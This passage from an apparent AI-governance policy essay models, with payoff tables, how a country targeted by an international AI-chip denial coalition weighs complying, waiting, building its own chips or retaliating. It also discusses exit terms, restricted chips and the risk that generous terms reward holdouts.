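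In the last row, if advance notice and an outside judge halve the target's estimate of the chance of a wrongful cut-off, remote access becomes worth 45 and the target accepts it without any delivered chips. Better promises can therefore replace some of the dangerous hardware, but only if they change what the target expects. Iran had a detailed agreement in 2018 and lost its relief anyway, so another country might see the same terms and still put the chance of a wrongful cut-off at 50%.

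Chips that could run existing models but not train new ones would ease the trade-off, because the target could keep them and the coalition would have less to fear. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), developing and testing such chips would take at least two years, and mass-producing them would add more time. A highly capable opponent could probably get around the limits by moving some operations to other chips. These chips would suit a country with few chip engineers better than they would suit China.

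### When denial becomes negotiable

Besides pausing or defying the coalition, a target can wait for the coalition to weaken, build its own chips or retaliate. In the illustration below, the loss from denial is again 100 and the value of the training runs is again 40. If the target complies, the chance that denial continues is 60% without exit terms and 20% with them. If it waits, the chance is 95%. Building chips adds a loss of 25 but cuts the loss from denial to 60. Retaliating adds a loss of 30 but lowers the chance that denial continues to 60%.

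| Option | Without exit terms | With exit terms | With exit terms, if the training runs are worth 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | −60 | −20 | −20 |
| Wait | −55 | −55 | −15 |
| Build its own chips | −42 | −42 | −2 |
| Retaliate | −50 | −50 | −10 |

Exit terms make complying clearly the best choice for the target country. Without them, complying is its worst choice and building its own chips is its best, which is roughly what China has done. The terms do not have to be perfect, because complying is better than building as long as the chance that denial continues anyway stays below 42%. A country that cannot build its own chips has worse alternatives, so it would accept a slightly weaker promise.

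The last column describes a government that thinks frontier AI will decide its future. For this government, every form of refusal beats complying, and better guarantees about chips can do little to change that. Even if relief were certain, complying would be worth 0, only slightly more than building. The coalition would have to reduce what the target gives up, for example by pausing too or accepting a looser cap.

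Escalation also stays attractive if it has worked before. If the target expects retaliation to lower the chance of continued denial to 30%, retaliating is as good for it as complying, even with exit terms. The H20 episode makes that expectation reasonable. A coalition that offers good terms but gives way to pressure teaches the target to apply more. To resist that pressure, the coalition would need stockpiles and alternative suppliers of critical minerals before it made the offer.

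According to *How to Catch a GPU*, hidden factories cannot make frontier AI chips today because the plants are too large and complex. Most countries would therefore give the coalition years of warning before making their own, but China already has a chip industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) acknowledges that chip restrictions encourage domestic supply chains. The Secure Chips Agreement it proposes would at least give states a route to looser restrictions if outsiders can verify their assurances.

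A target can also comply while continuing to build chips as insurance in case relief is withdrawn. The coalition would probably have to tolerate some of this production under monitoring. Forbidding it would make the pause safer in the short run, but the target would then depend entirely on the promise of lasting relief, which it trusts least.

### Would generous terms reward holding out?

If a state that joins the coalition at once gets only the right to buy monitored chips, while one that resists for three years also gets guarantees and a tariff cut, the next state will have a reason to resist. Governments do extract payments this way. Pauly describes how Turkey obtained billions of euros in aid from the European Union in 2016 by threatening to send refugees into Europe. A government might even start an AI training programme to be paid to stop it.

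The usual reply is that ending a punishment is not a gift, which is in line with Pauly's distinction between assurances and carrots. Patell and Guest answer a related complaint, that reassuring adversaries means making concessions to them. They argue that restraint would serve American interests by making war less likely, and that during the Cold War Washington sometimes shaped its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory. Likewise, a coalition that fears superhuman AI gains more from the pause than from the holdout's continued suffering.

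That reply covers restored sales and the guarantees attached to them, which are a small burden for an honest coalition. It does not cover tariff cuts or investment, which are payments and could attract imitators. The coalition could limit the incentive to hold out by giving early members every guarantee that it later offers a holdout. The holdout would then have gone without chips for three years and returned to the same terms as everyone else.

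A holdout might still join with better models than the other members have, because it kept training after they stopped, and it could then keep running those models as a member. A cut-off date would remove this advantage by barring latecomers from using any model above the cap that they trained after the coalition published its offer. But the holdout would then have more to give up by joining, and inspectors would have to check which models its data centres were running as well as whether they were training new ones.
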